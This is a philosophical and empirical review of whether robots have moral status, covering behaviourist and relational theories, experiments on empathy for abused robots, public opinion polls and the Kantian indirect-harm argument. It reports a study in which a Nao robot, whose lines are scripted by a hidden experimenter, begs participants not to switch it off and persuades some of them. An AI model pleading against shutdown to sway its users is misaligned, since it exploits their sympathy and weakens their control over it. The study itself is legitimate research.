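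Danaher could also let the test include a robot's internal workings, because he counts brain activity as behaviour. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, objects that this is just ordinary cognitive science, since behaviourists traditionally refused to look inside. Danaher would answer that we only know what internal workings mean because we once checked them against behaviour. That is true, but it does not follow that we should trust behaviour over internal workings whenever the two conflict. Doctors learned to read X-rays by comparing them with patients' injuries, and they can now find a fracture in a patient who walks normally.

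Danaher also cannot stay neutral, as he hopes to, about which property makes a being matter. He says a robot need not sweat to pass his test. Smids asks how he knows, since sweating is also behaviour in Danaher's broad sense. Danaher can set sweating aside only by assuming that something else, such as thought or feeling, counts. People applying his test would therefore have to settle some of the questions about consciousness that it was supposed to let them avoid.

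### Imitation

A company may build a robot to make people believe it has moral status. Müller compares such a robot to something that walks, swims and quacks like a duck but isn't one. We might have good reason to think it was a duck and still be wrong.

Danaher accepts that robots could deceive us, but says that only more behaviour could expose the deception. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him running up and down the street the next day, you have reason to think he was faking, but not if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone. Similarly, if a robot keeps up its pain behaviour however closely we examine it, Danaher thinks we cannot call it fake merely because we suspect the robot feels nothing.

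This reply is much weaker for a system that has learned to imitate people. Engineers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of pain, fear and grief. A model can therefore complain convincingly whether or not it feels anything, so its complaints are poor evidence of whether it does. Questioning it further may not help, because the writing also contains good answers to such questions. The friend with the limp gave himself away because keeping up a pretence is tiresome, but a robot does not tire of it.

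Behaviour could still provide some evidence. Suppose a robot damaged its arm and protected it for weeks, even when alone, though nobody had programmed it to do this and it had no examples to copy. That would be much stronger evidence than a fluent complaint. Danaher could welcome this test, since it relies on watching what the robot does. But to see why the behaviour was surprising, we would need to know how engineers had built and trained the robot, which is the kind of evidence Smids wants to include.

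Smids accepts that behaviour is enough in the single case of human beings. Once someone's behaviour confirms that she is human, we know that she matters, even if we disagree about why. He therefore urges caution about building androids that look and act just like people. If we came to think that such androids mattered less than we do, we might start to doubt whether real people matter, because we couldn't be sure they weren't androids.

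### The relational approach

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, suggested in 2010 that moral consideration could be based on people's relationships with robots. He observed that robots would probably fail the usual tests for moral status for a long time, while people were already treating some of them as more than tools. Gunkel developed a similar view, and the two have often written together.

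In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) criticise what they call the "properties approach", in which we choose a property that is sufficient for moral status, such as sentience, and grant or withhold that status depending on whether an entity has the property. They object that we cannot be sure which property to choose or which entities have it. Danaher agrees that we cannot be sure which entities have it, and tries to solve this problem by appealing to behaviour. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further and argue that the properties approach gets the order wrong, because people first respond to something as a being that matters and only afterwards "find" the properties that justify the response.

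*Thinking unwise* describes how our relationship with an animal changes once we name it, give it a home and stroke it, and how we may then reconsider its moral status. A family can treat a puppy as a member without a theory of canine consciousness. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that industrial farming does the opposite, turning animals into things by defining them as raw material for food and clothing.

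Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins when we encounter another person. For Levinas, the other's "face" makes a demand on us before we have worked out what sort of being we are facing, and we have to respond, even if only by turning away. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel argues that animals and robots can make this demand too. To take on a face in this sense is to become someone others must answer to, so a robot would not need eyes and a mouth.

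Coeckelbergh is more interested in what shapes our response before we encounter a robot. *The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) examines the conditions that make it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all, including language. A nurse who calls a robot "she" has already begun to treat it differently from a nurse who calls it "the unit". In later work, he argues that declaring that something has moral status helps to create that status.

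Neither philosopher offers a rule for deciding which robots to protect. Gunkel has written that he cannot say whether even one particular robot should have rights. Danaher considers this the critical difference between their approach and his own, because his test is meant to give an answer.

### One robot loved and one ignored

Paro is a robotic seal that people treat rather like a pet. Suppose a woman in a care home has named her Paro, talks to it every morning and sleeps with it beside her. An identical Paro has been in a storeroom since it left the factory. Danaher would give both seals the same status because they behave the same way when switched on. He asks why a robot that acted just like a human should count for less because it had no name or home, and it is hard to think of a good reason.

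Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, uses Paro to distinguish two versions of the relational approach. If actual relationships matter, the woman has responsibilities to her own seal but none to the one in the storeroom. If it is enough that people could form a relationship with a Paro, both seals count. But the ability to attract human affection looks like a property that every Paro has, so this second version returns to the properties-based approach that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject.

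They might reply that we should ask why one seal is in a storeroom, just as they ask what conditions exclude farm animals from moral concern. The question is powerful for pigs because most people think a pig suffers in a factory farm whether or not anyone has named it. It has much less force for a machine in a box, unless we already think the machine can suffer or lose something.

Müller has a simpler explanation of why the two seals seem different. He says things people care about have a "derived moral status". Stepping on someone's teddy bear would be wrong, but only because the bear matters to its owner. By the same reasoning, someone who smashed the woman's Paro would wrong the woman. This indirect duty gives the right answer without supposing that either seal is a moral patient.

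Suppose the woman then dies and nobody else cares about her seal. On Müller's account, most of the reason to protect it is gone, except for any respect we owe to her memory. If only actual relationships matter, the seal seems to lose its standing too. So the two views agree about the seal before and after her death, although Müller need not claim that anyone ever owed the seal anything.

### Relativism and unloved people

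Müller mainly objects that the relational approach allows anything to have moral status. He likes good pencils and wants people to treat his with care. If feeling responsible for something is enough to give it moral status, his pencils have it, which is absurd. The conclusion is just as absurd if a whole society worships pencils. Outsiders should respect the worshippers' customs, but they don't have to believe that the pencils themselves matter.

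If people's attitudes can give moral status to a robot, Müller finds it hard to see why they could not also take it away from a person. Yet we would not conclude, he says, that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thought so. If attitudes did decide moral status, a man whom everybody despises would have no claim against ill-treatment, although he is one of the people who most need protection from it.

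Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that a relational ethics can have standards. They prefer the word "pluralism", and quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who said that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. Coeckelbergh adds that moral status, once established, becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will. This is a reasonable answer to the case of one man and his pencils, but not to that of the red-haired women, whose exclusion might itself be a firmly established social fact.

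Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also point out that societies have long used supposed properties, such as rationality, to exclude people. But if a society wrongly denies that some people are rational, a critic can say that it has made a factual mistake. If status depends only on social recognition, it is harder to say what the society has got wrong.

Levinas offers a better defence, because he does not think a relationship requires affection. A stranger at the door makes a demand on me even if I dislike him, and I can fail to meet it. The despised man would therefore keep his claim on everyone he met. But if the demand does not depend on how I feel, Gunkel needs to explain why a robot can make it and a pencil cannot. He cannot say that the robot is sentient or intelligent, because he would then be relying on its properties. If he says that people respond to robots but not to pencils, he makes the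 demand depend on our response.

One could also combine the two approaches, so that sentience protects every human being while relationships can add further claims. The legal scholar Joshua Gellers takes an explicitly relational approach but, according to Sætra, accepts that it must rely partly on properties. The combined version is probably the safest for people, but it gives up the claim that relationships come first.

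### Are humans still at the centre?

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present their relational approach as a way to stop treating humans as the measure of everything. Sætra doubts that it succeeds. He distinguishes the view that humans matter most from the view that things have whatever value humans find in them. The relational approach avoids the first view but seems to depend on the second, since a robot's standing comes from how people perceive and treat it. The relationship is also one-sided, because nothing needs to happen inside the robot. Sætra notes that Gunkel had himself criticised Darling's proposal for making everything depend on how "we" see things.

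In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball. Sætra asks who decides whether the friendship gives the ball moral standing. If the man decides, a child's security blanket may qualify too. If other people decide, they need criteria, and those criteria will probably refer to the thing's own properties.

Sætra also argues that properties determine relationships, since people bond with social robots because engineers give the robots features that encourage bonding. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to ignore properties. They focus on how properties appear to us within a relationship because, they argue, we never have access to a thing as it is in itself. They counter that the properties approach has itself always been a disguised form of relationalism.

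The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks Gunkel is probably right that we do not usually identify someone's mental properties before working out how to treat them. But he denies that this makes the properties unimportant. If a family learns that the anaesthetic failed during their dog's operation, they have good reason to be horrified because the dog felt pain, even though they loved it long before they thought about its nervous system.

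Surveys do not settle whether people's beliefs about robots or their relationships with them come first. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022), an editorial for a collection of research, describes a Dutch team's finding that people's willingness to grant robots rights depended largely on what they believed robots could think and feel. This seems to support the properties approach, but a relational theorist could reply that people who already feel close to robots attribute thoughts and feelings to them as a justification. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change people's beliefs and their relationships separately.

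### Machines as social partners

The disagreement has continued as machines have become better companions. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh now apply their approach to AI in general, and contrast it with Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025), which bases the case for AI welfare on the probability that AI systems are sentient. In their view, someone who dismisses an AI as "just a machine" overlooks how language and culture shape what we take a machine to be. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), by contrast, rejects judging social robots solely by their relationships with humans, and defends a test based on qualities such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness.

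Some philosophers have also used relationships to explain why human beings matter, so that human status would not depend on any special talent. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI creates a problem for this account as well as for accounts based on human traits. If people can have conversations, friendships and even romances with machines, neither the ability to converse nor being loved clearly sets humans apart.

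With conversational systems, unlike Paro, it is also hard to say what the user is attached to. The woman in the care home can point to the seal she loves, but someone who loves a chatbot may be attached to a character that a company runs on many computers at once and can change overnight with an update. Müller observes that it is easier to say what counts as one physical robot than what counts as one AI system, and that an artificial system often has no particular body or self that could hold a moral status. A relational theorist would have to say whether the user's relationship is with the character, the underlying model or the company's service before saying what anyone owes it.

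## How do people react when a robot is harmed?

The relational approach starts from how people respond to robots, and Darling's case for protective laws depends partly on whether people find robot abuse distressing. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the mid-2000s, mostly by asking people to harm a robot or to watch someone else harm one.

In the most famous demonstration, at a workshop in 2013, Darling gave people toy robot dinosaurs called Pleos and let them play for an hour. Then she handed out knives and hatchets and told them to attack the toys. They refused, even when she said they could save their own dinosaur by destroying someone else's. A man hit one with his hatchet only after she threatened to destroy every Pleo unless somebody destroyed one. The room fell silent for a few seconds, according to a BBC report quoted in *Should Robots Have Rights?* in Smithsonian Magazine.

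Darling's result is anecdotal because she had no comparison group. She would have needed a group that had never touched a Pleo to learn whether the hour of play mattered, and a group with ordinary stuffed dinosaurs to learn whether it mattered that the toys were robots. People may also refuse to smash a toy because it is expensive or because others are watching. Everyone was in the same room, so one person's reluctance could easily have influenced the rest.

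### Harming a robot on request

In more controlled settings, people have mostly done what the experimenter asked. In 2005, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's original, an experimenter told participants to give a student stronger and stronger electric shocks for making mistakes. The student received no shocks but acted as if he were in pain and eventually begged the participant to stop. Every one of Bartneck's participants gave the robot the maximum of 450 volts, whereas 40% went that far in the matching experiment with a human victim, according to Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*

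The participants obeyed, but they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. Their obedience doesn't show that they were willing to cause suffering, since they may have felt sorry for the robot while believing that it could not be hurt.

Bartneck also asked people to destroy a small robot called a Microbug with a hammer, and all of them did. Most giggled or laughed as they struck it. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the laughter may have released tension, as it seemed to in Milgram's laboratory, and they doubt that a Microbug is lifelike enough for people to apply social rules to it. The difference from Darling's workshop could be due to the dinosaur's looks, the hour people spent playing with it, the presence of a group or the authority of the experimenter.

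Horstmann and colleagues studied a milder act, switching a robot off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept strictly to the task with the others. The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the cases Nao responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

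Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for Nao, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave reasons unrelated to sympathy, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of pressing the wrong button.

The people who did switch Nao off took an average of 10 seconds when it pleaded with them, compared with less than 5 seconds when it did not. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike throughout suddenly pleaded, and took only about 6 seconds when the plea followed a friendly conversation. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden outburst confused people because it did not fit their impression of the machine. Participants found the friendly robot more likeable, and those who liked the robot more felt more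 stress after the decision. But liking it did not make them hesitate longer, which suggests that the delay was not a measure of compassion.

After the robot Nao begged 43 people not to switch it off, the plea persuaded 13 of them to leave it on, and the other 30 switched it off anyway. An experimenter in another room was secretly controlling Nao and choosing its scripted lines.

Volunteers in a laboratory also know that someone may be observing them, and these volunteers could see the cameras. When researchers put a Nao in a semi-public place for a study published in 2013, people were sometimes rude to it, though others were curious, polite or concerned. Horstmann and colleagues list several studies with similar results, including one from 2015 on how social robots might escape abuse by children, in which nobody had told the children to mistreat a robot. Adults also attack delivery robots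 in the street, so some people's reluctance to harm a robot in a laboratory is a poor guide to how safe a robot will be outside it.

### Watching someone else do it

Other researchers have asked people only to watch, which makes it possible to measure their physical reactions. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed each participant a video of a person treating a Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. They recorded physiological arousal, which shows in signs such as sweatier skin. According to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the study had 40 participants, and the robot purred and babbled in the kind video and made crying and choking noises in the other.

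People were more aroused during the torture video, felt worse after it and expressed concern for the robot. This is better evidence than the workshop because it compares each person's reaction to abuse with their own reaction to kindness. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the violence from the effect of the crying and choking sounds, which might upset people even without a robot.

Participants who had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people object to robot abuse because they have bonded with the robot, although ten minutes is much less than the years an owner might spend with a companion robot.

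In a second experiment, which Bushwick also reports, 14 people lay in a brain scanner and watched someone either coddle or torture a person dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box. Affection towards the person and towards the robot produced similar brain responses, but abuse of the person caused more concern than abuse of the robot. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in responses to affection, so the difference it found in responses to abuse is more informative.

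Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. Some pictures showed a painful event, such as a knife cutting a finger, while in the matching harmless picture the blade was a short distance away. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, responses to painful and harmless pictures differed clearly only for human hands. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a stronger response than harmless ones for both human and robot hands.

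Suzuki and colleagues think the early response to the robot was weaker because people find it harder to imagine themselves in a robot's position. They present this cautiously because the difference between the early responses to humans and robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, and a gripper with no fingers might have produced no response at all.

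The most recent brain study, *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It used photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with and without a needle piercing them. When 63 people online described what the faces seemed to feel, "pain" was the most common word for both the humans and the robots with needles. "Broken" was among the ten most common words for the robots but not for the humans.

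In the main experiment, 39 students looked at the photographs while sensors on their foreheads tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The sensors detected no significant difference between human and robot pain. However, they also detected none between faces with and without a needle, even when the faces were human, so the result cannot show that the brain treats robots and humans alike. The students rated the human faces as being in more pain overall, but the needle raised their ratings of human and robot faces by about the same amount.

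People who feel less for a robot than for a person may still judge its attacker just as harshly. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of either a human or a robot being abused in the same ways. They found no significant difference in how moral participants judged the behaviour to be. This is consistent with the brain studies, because a viewer can condemn the attacker for cruelty without believing that the victim suffered.

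### A spider, a pair of legs and a humanoid

The fullest recent study of how a robot's form affects these reactions is *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its 201 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, each watched one of three randomly assigned videos lasting about 35 seconds. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by Unitree.

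The viewers reported how angry and how guilty they felt. Software also used their webcams to count angry facial expressions that lasted less than a second. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

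Both of the more human-like robots made people angrier than the spider did, with no significant difference between the two. For guilt, only the two-legged robot scored clearly higher than the spider. Yang and colleagues describe the humanoid's guilt score as significantly higher too, but their comparison of the humanoid with the spider does not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The paper's title refers to the "uncanny valley", the idea that people find a robot creepy when it looks nearly but not quite human. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether creepiness would make viewers care less about abuse. Viewers found the two-legged robot the creepiest, yet they reported at least as much anger about its abuse as about the humanoid's, and their faces showed more anger. The facial result deserves some caution, since even this group averaged fewer than one brief angry expression for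 every two people. A webcam program may also misclassify a frown of concentration as anger.

Viewers' written comments differed as well. Many who saw the spider assumed it was being tested on how well it could walk with damaged legs. Some felt sorry for it but called their sympathy irrational. Those who saw the two-legged robot wrote about bullying, and one imagined a small child as the victim. The humanoid reminded people of a defenceless animal or child. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to its "animal-like, four-legged" form. This is puzzling because their later paper identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid.

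The study's main weakness is that the three videos differed in much more than the robots. Pulling off a robot's legs could pass for an engineering test, but taunting one is clearly mockery. The people in the two-legged and humanoid videos were also laughing. Viewers may therefore have been angrier because the attackers behaved like bullies rather than because the robots looked more human. A better experiment would show the same person doing the same thing to each robot. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an online sample may not represent people in general and that watching a video is different from being there.

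Despite this, they recommend giving human-like features to robots that work where people might abuse them, such as public places and schools. The advice conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Garza's emotional alignment policy, under which a machine should not inspire more concern than it deserves. A delivery company might save money on repairs if its robots looked like children, but passers-by would then worry about machines that feel nothing.

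### What people want the law to do

Yang and colleagues also asked whether society should have rules or laws to protect robots. Viewers of the spider mostly discussed property law, and several thought it already protected robots well enough. More viewers of the two-legged robot said that new laws might become necessary as technology improved, with responsibility shared among individuals, companies and the government. Viewers of the humanoid were the most divided. One wanted robots to have a right to exist, while another asked whether we would protect a toaster just because it looked human.

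A second paper, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), analyses the answers by the viewers' moral outlook. It is probably not a separate confirmation, because both papers report the same number of participants, average age and anger scores. The researchers calculated how much more each person cared about harm and fairness than about loyalty, authority and purity, and called the half with the higher scores more "progressive".

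Both the more and the less progressive participants generally rejected special protection for the spider robot. Among the 68 less progressive people who saw one of the other two robots, about 40% supported some form of legal protection and 60% opposed it. Supporters tended to appeal to social order, and one thought robots should have the same rights against mistreatment as animals. More progressive participants often said that protection should depend on future developments, such as robots becoming sentient or joining families. These differences come from the researchers' reading of written answers, but the numerical scores showed no significant evidence that moral outlook changed the effect of the robot's form.

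Even after watching people kick a human-like robot, many viewers did not want a law against it. But people may like some kinds of protection much more than others. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US residents recruited online to rate eleven possible rights for future AI programs and robots, both before and after reading a short presentation meant to correct misconceptions about legal personhood. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

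| Right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
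| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right with an average rating above neutral, and only slightly. Overall, it made no difference whether the questions were about robots or AI programs without bodies. In a smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and region, the rights ranked in much the same order.

The presentations made people more favourable to the other ten rights. The most effective one gave examples of non-human things that already have legal rights, such as corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River. People spent only about a minute and a half reading, so their opinions may not have been very firm. Lima and colleagues also admit that the presentations leaned towards supporting rights. Nobody read an argument against robot rights, which might have moved opinion just as easily the other way.

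Support for protecting robots from cruelty was noticeably lower when the statement used the word "right" than when it expressed the same idea without that word. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to robots is unacceptable but do not think that giving robots a right is a reasonable response.

Someone can consistently support a ban on harming robots without thinking they should have rights, since the law already protects monuments that have none. She might support the ban because cruelty upsets onlookers, or because she thinks it reflects badly on the person who does it, and neither reason requires a robot to be a legal person. Yang's viewers often gave the second reason, and one called picking on something that can't fight back "a moral failing".

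The low score for a right to life fits the same pattern. Most people see nothing wrong with switching off a machine they have finished using, but many dislike seeing someone torment it. The law often treats animals in a similar way. A farmer may kill a cow for meat but may not torture it first, and the ban on torture does not make the cow a legal person.

This distinction matters for interpreting the latest US poll. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people on 1–4 June 2026 and asked registered voters whether AI should always be a tool under human control or whether advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% said AI should always be a tool, 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible, and 12% were not sure. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, 21% among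 people aged 18 to 29, and 24% among Black respondents.

The poll is strong evidence that American voters do not want AI systems to become legal persons. It is a poor guide to whether they would support a ban on robot abuse, because the questions were about AI in general and offered no option between a tool and a holder of rights. Someone who wants AI to remain a tool could still support a fine for beating up a humanoid robot in front of children. Lima's survey suggests that many people hold both views, but it is six years old and its participants were imagining future machines. Researchers could settle the matter fairly easily by surveying one group of people about both personhood and a specific ban.

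### From what people feel to what robots are owed

Even unanimous support for a ban would not show that anyone owes anything to a robot. Yang's viewers were angrier about the humanoid than about the spider, but there is no reason to think the humanoid could feel more. If engineers built a robot spider that suffered when someone pulled off its legs, the same viewers might still assume they were watching a durability test. People who left Nao on because they pitied it were responding to a line that a researcher had written, so their pity was not evidence that Nao was afraid.

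Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would tie a robot's standing more closely to how people respond to it. But even on their view, the experiments would not settle whether a robot has standing, since a viewer's anger after a 35-second video is at most a starting point for working out shared moral standards.

The findings more directly support the case for protecting robots for people's sake. If watching robot abuse distresses people, that is a reason not to abuse robots in front of them, even if robots feel nothing. But this reason does not apply to a man who buys a Pleo and destroys it in private. To object to that for other people's sake, one would have to show that it affects how he treats them afterwards.

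## Does cruelty to robots make people crueller to each other?

The most influential argument for protecting robots that feel nothing is that a man who smashes his own robot, even in private, may become a worse person, and other people may later suffer for it. The argument comes from what Immanuel Kant said about animals in the eighteenth century.

Flattery explains in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that Kant accepted that animals can feel but thought that we have direct duties only to rational beings. In Kant's example, a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work violates no duty to the dog. But he damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kindness to dogs is therefore an indirect duty, which the man owes to other people.

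### Darling's argument

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether the law should give robotic companions limited protection of the kind it gives animals. Her Kantian argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. People respond to social robots as if they were alive.
2. Abusing something that people respond to in this way may weaken their compassion, or teach them and anyone watching to be cruel to people and animals.
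3. Lawmakers may restrict what people do in order to prevent this.
4. So lawmakers may protect social robots from abuse, even if the robots feel nothing.

The experiments on empathy with robots support the first premise fairly well. Most of the dispute is about the second.

In Flattery's more cautious version of the argument, regularly treating "sentient-like" robots badly makes us more likely to treat humans badly. We ought to avoid things that have this effect, so we ought to avoid treating such robots badly. Because the premise is about regular mistreatment, one kick may not matter. The conclusion is about how people should behave, so justifying a law requires a further step, which Flattery admits is difficult. Drinking and stressful jobs such as policing probably also make people more likely to mistreat others, but hardly anyone would ban them for that reason. A lawmaker would therefore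 need to know whether robot abuse causes harm and roughly how much.

Darling combines two different claims. She writes that our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", which is an expressive claim that abuse shows what the abuser is already like. She also writes that people who treat animals inhumanely "become inhumane persons", which is a causal claim that abuse changes the abuser. Either could be true without the other. For example, a cruel man might smash robots for years without becoming crueller, and a kind woman might slowly harden if her job was to break them.

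### Does it matter that we know robots feel nothing?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object that comparing robots with animals ignores the most important difference, that animals suffer and robots do not. This difference is a strong reason to think that beating a dog is worse than beating a robot. It is a weaker objection to the Kantian argument, because Kant did not base the duty not to be cruel to dogs on their suffering. His argument requires that a dog's yelp resemble a human cry, so that someone who learns to ignore one may find it easier to ignore the other, and a robot's yelp might have the same effect.

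*Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (Sweeney, 2022) makes the objection harder to answer by basing it on what people believe about robots rather than on whether robots suffer. We believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but we do not believe this of a robot, so a man who ignores a robot's yelp is getting used to ignoring what he knows is a sound effect.

Flattery replies that our moral reactions do not follow our beliefs very closely. In 2015, the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, which scrambled to regain its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although they knew that Spot was a machine. If people react this way despite their beliefs, repeatedly suppressing these reactions might weaken them, and people need the same reactions when they deal with each other.

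The viewers' anger is good evidence that people can feel sympathy for something they know to be a machine. But it doesn't show that suppressing this sympathy in one setting weakens it in others. Surgeons have to stop flinching when they cut into skin, and this doesn't seem to make them more willing to hurt people outside work. Unlike someone who beats a robot for fun, though, a surgeon has a good reason for what she does. Only observing people's later behaviour could settle whether that difference matters.

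Sweeney thinks a social robot is more like a character in a film than like a pet. On her "fictional dualism" model, a robot is a mechanical object to which we add an imaginary personality. If we pity a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, we have imagined that it wants to get out. People who cry at a film may be laughing a few minutes later, and she expects distress over a damaged robot to fade in the same way. This seems right for a short video of a stranger's robot, but it is less obvious for a companion robot that someone has lived with for years, because a film ends after two hours and its characters do not respond to the viewer.

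Children may find it harder than adults to separate how they treat robots from how they treat people. The writer David Levy worries that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may conclude that they can treat people this way. Sweeney answers that children who see a parent hit a crashed laptop do not draw that conclusion. But the comparison is not close, because a laptop has no face and does not cry. A 2021 study led by Alexis Hiniker supports her better. It suggested that children did not carry ways of talking they had practised with artificial agents into their general conversations with people. This is some evidence that children separate the two, although the study concerned habits of speech, which are very different from cruelty.

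### What the research says about later behaviour

Researchers could test the causal claim directly by asking some people to mistreat a robot regularly and others to treat it well, then comparing how the two groups treat other people. Flattery, whose sources run to 2022, knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to treat humans badly. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, believe that robot abuse corrupts people, but acknowledge that systematic long-term studies are lacking. Darling thinks that getting used to cruelty towards lifelike robots might make us crueller, but said in an interview with the MIT Alumni Association, "We don't know the answer". The experiments on Pleo, Nao and other robots measured what people did to the robot or felt about it, not how they later treated people.

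Writers on both sides therefore rely on comparisons, mostly with violent video games and with cruelty to animals.

Players of violent video games hurt characters who seem to suffer but do not. According to Flattery, the American Psychological Association found in a 2020 resolution that these games were associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and with less empathy and helpfulness. Flattery grants that nobody has conclusively shown that the games cause real-world violence.

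The association between violent video games and aggression is probably real but small. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 children and young people for between three months and four years. They adjusted for participants' initial aggression and other differences between them. A player whose exposure to violent games was one standard deviation above average could expect to be about 0.08 standard deviations more physically aggressive later. In men's height, 0.08 standard deviations is roughly half a centimetre.

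Sweeney views games more favourably. She points out that the media blamed them for American school shootings while neglecting the killers' depression and isolation. She also cites research in which adolescents who played computer games had better mental health and closer families. She rightly warns that a correlation between gaming and shooting does not show that one causes the other. The same warning applies to her evidence, because adolescents from happy families may have more opportunity to play.

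Researchers have disagreed about the effects of media violence for decades. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps that scorn each other. Many social psychologists think it obvious that violent media increase violent behaviour, while many scholars of games and culture emphasise that media violence has had no demonstrable effect on national crime rates. Both camps could be partly right, since an effect of the size that Prescott and colleagues found might be hard to detect in national statistics.

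Games are also an imperfect guide to robots. A player kills by pressing buttons, whereas kicking a humanoid robot involves much the same movement as kicking a person, as Sweeney concedes. Flattery adds that people probably respond more strongly to a physical robot than to a character on a screen. These differences suggest that an hour of abusing a robot might do more harm than an hour of gaming. But many people play violent games for thousands of hours, and few are likely to spend that long beating robots.

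Kant's original claim was about cruelty to animals, where the correlation with cruelty to people is much stronger. Darling cites abuse-reporting laws in many US states, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. In 1999, the sociologist Arnold Arluke and three colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with those of 153 of their neighbours. The animal abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violence against people.

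However, Arluke and colleagues also looked at which offence came first. If cruelty to animals were practice for violence against people, it should usually have come earlier, but they found that it was no more likely to come before the other offences than after them. This fits better with Sweeney's suggestion that some underlying trait, such as a general tendency to aggression, leads the same people to harm both animals and humans. But criminal records don't reliably show which behaviour started first, because a man first convicted of cruelty at 30 may have been hurting animals since he was 10.

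Flattery cites a later review by Eleonora Gullone as significant support for a link between cruelty to animals and violence to humans, but acknowledges that research has neither established nor ruled out that the cruelty causes the violence. Flattery also thinks the cruelty would still be harmful if an underlying trait explained the link. Torturing animals may entrench a person's lack of empathy, and abusing robots might do the same. This is plausible, but it is also a causal claim, and the correlation supports it no better than it supports Kant's claim.

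Even if researchers proved that cruelty to animals made people violent, it would not follow that cruelty to robots did. Someone who tortures a dog is not stopped by real suffering, but torturing a robot may not show whether a person would be. All of Bartneck's volunteers hit a small robot with a hammer when he asked them to, and probably few of them were dangerous.

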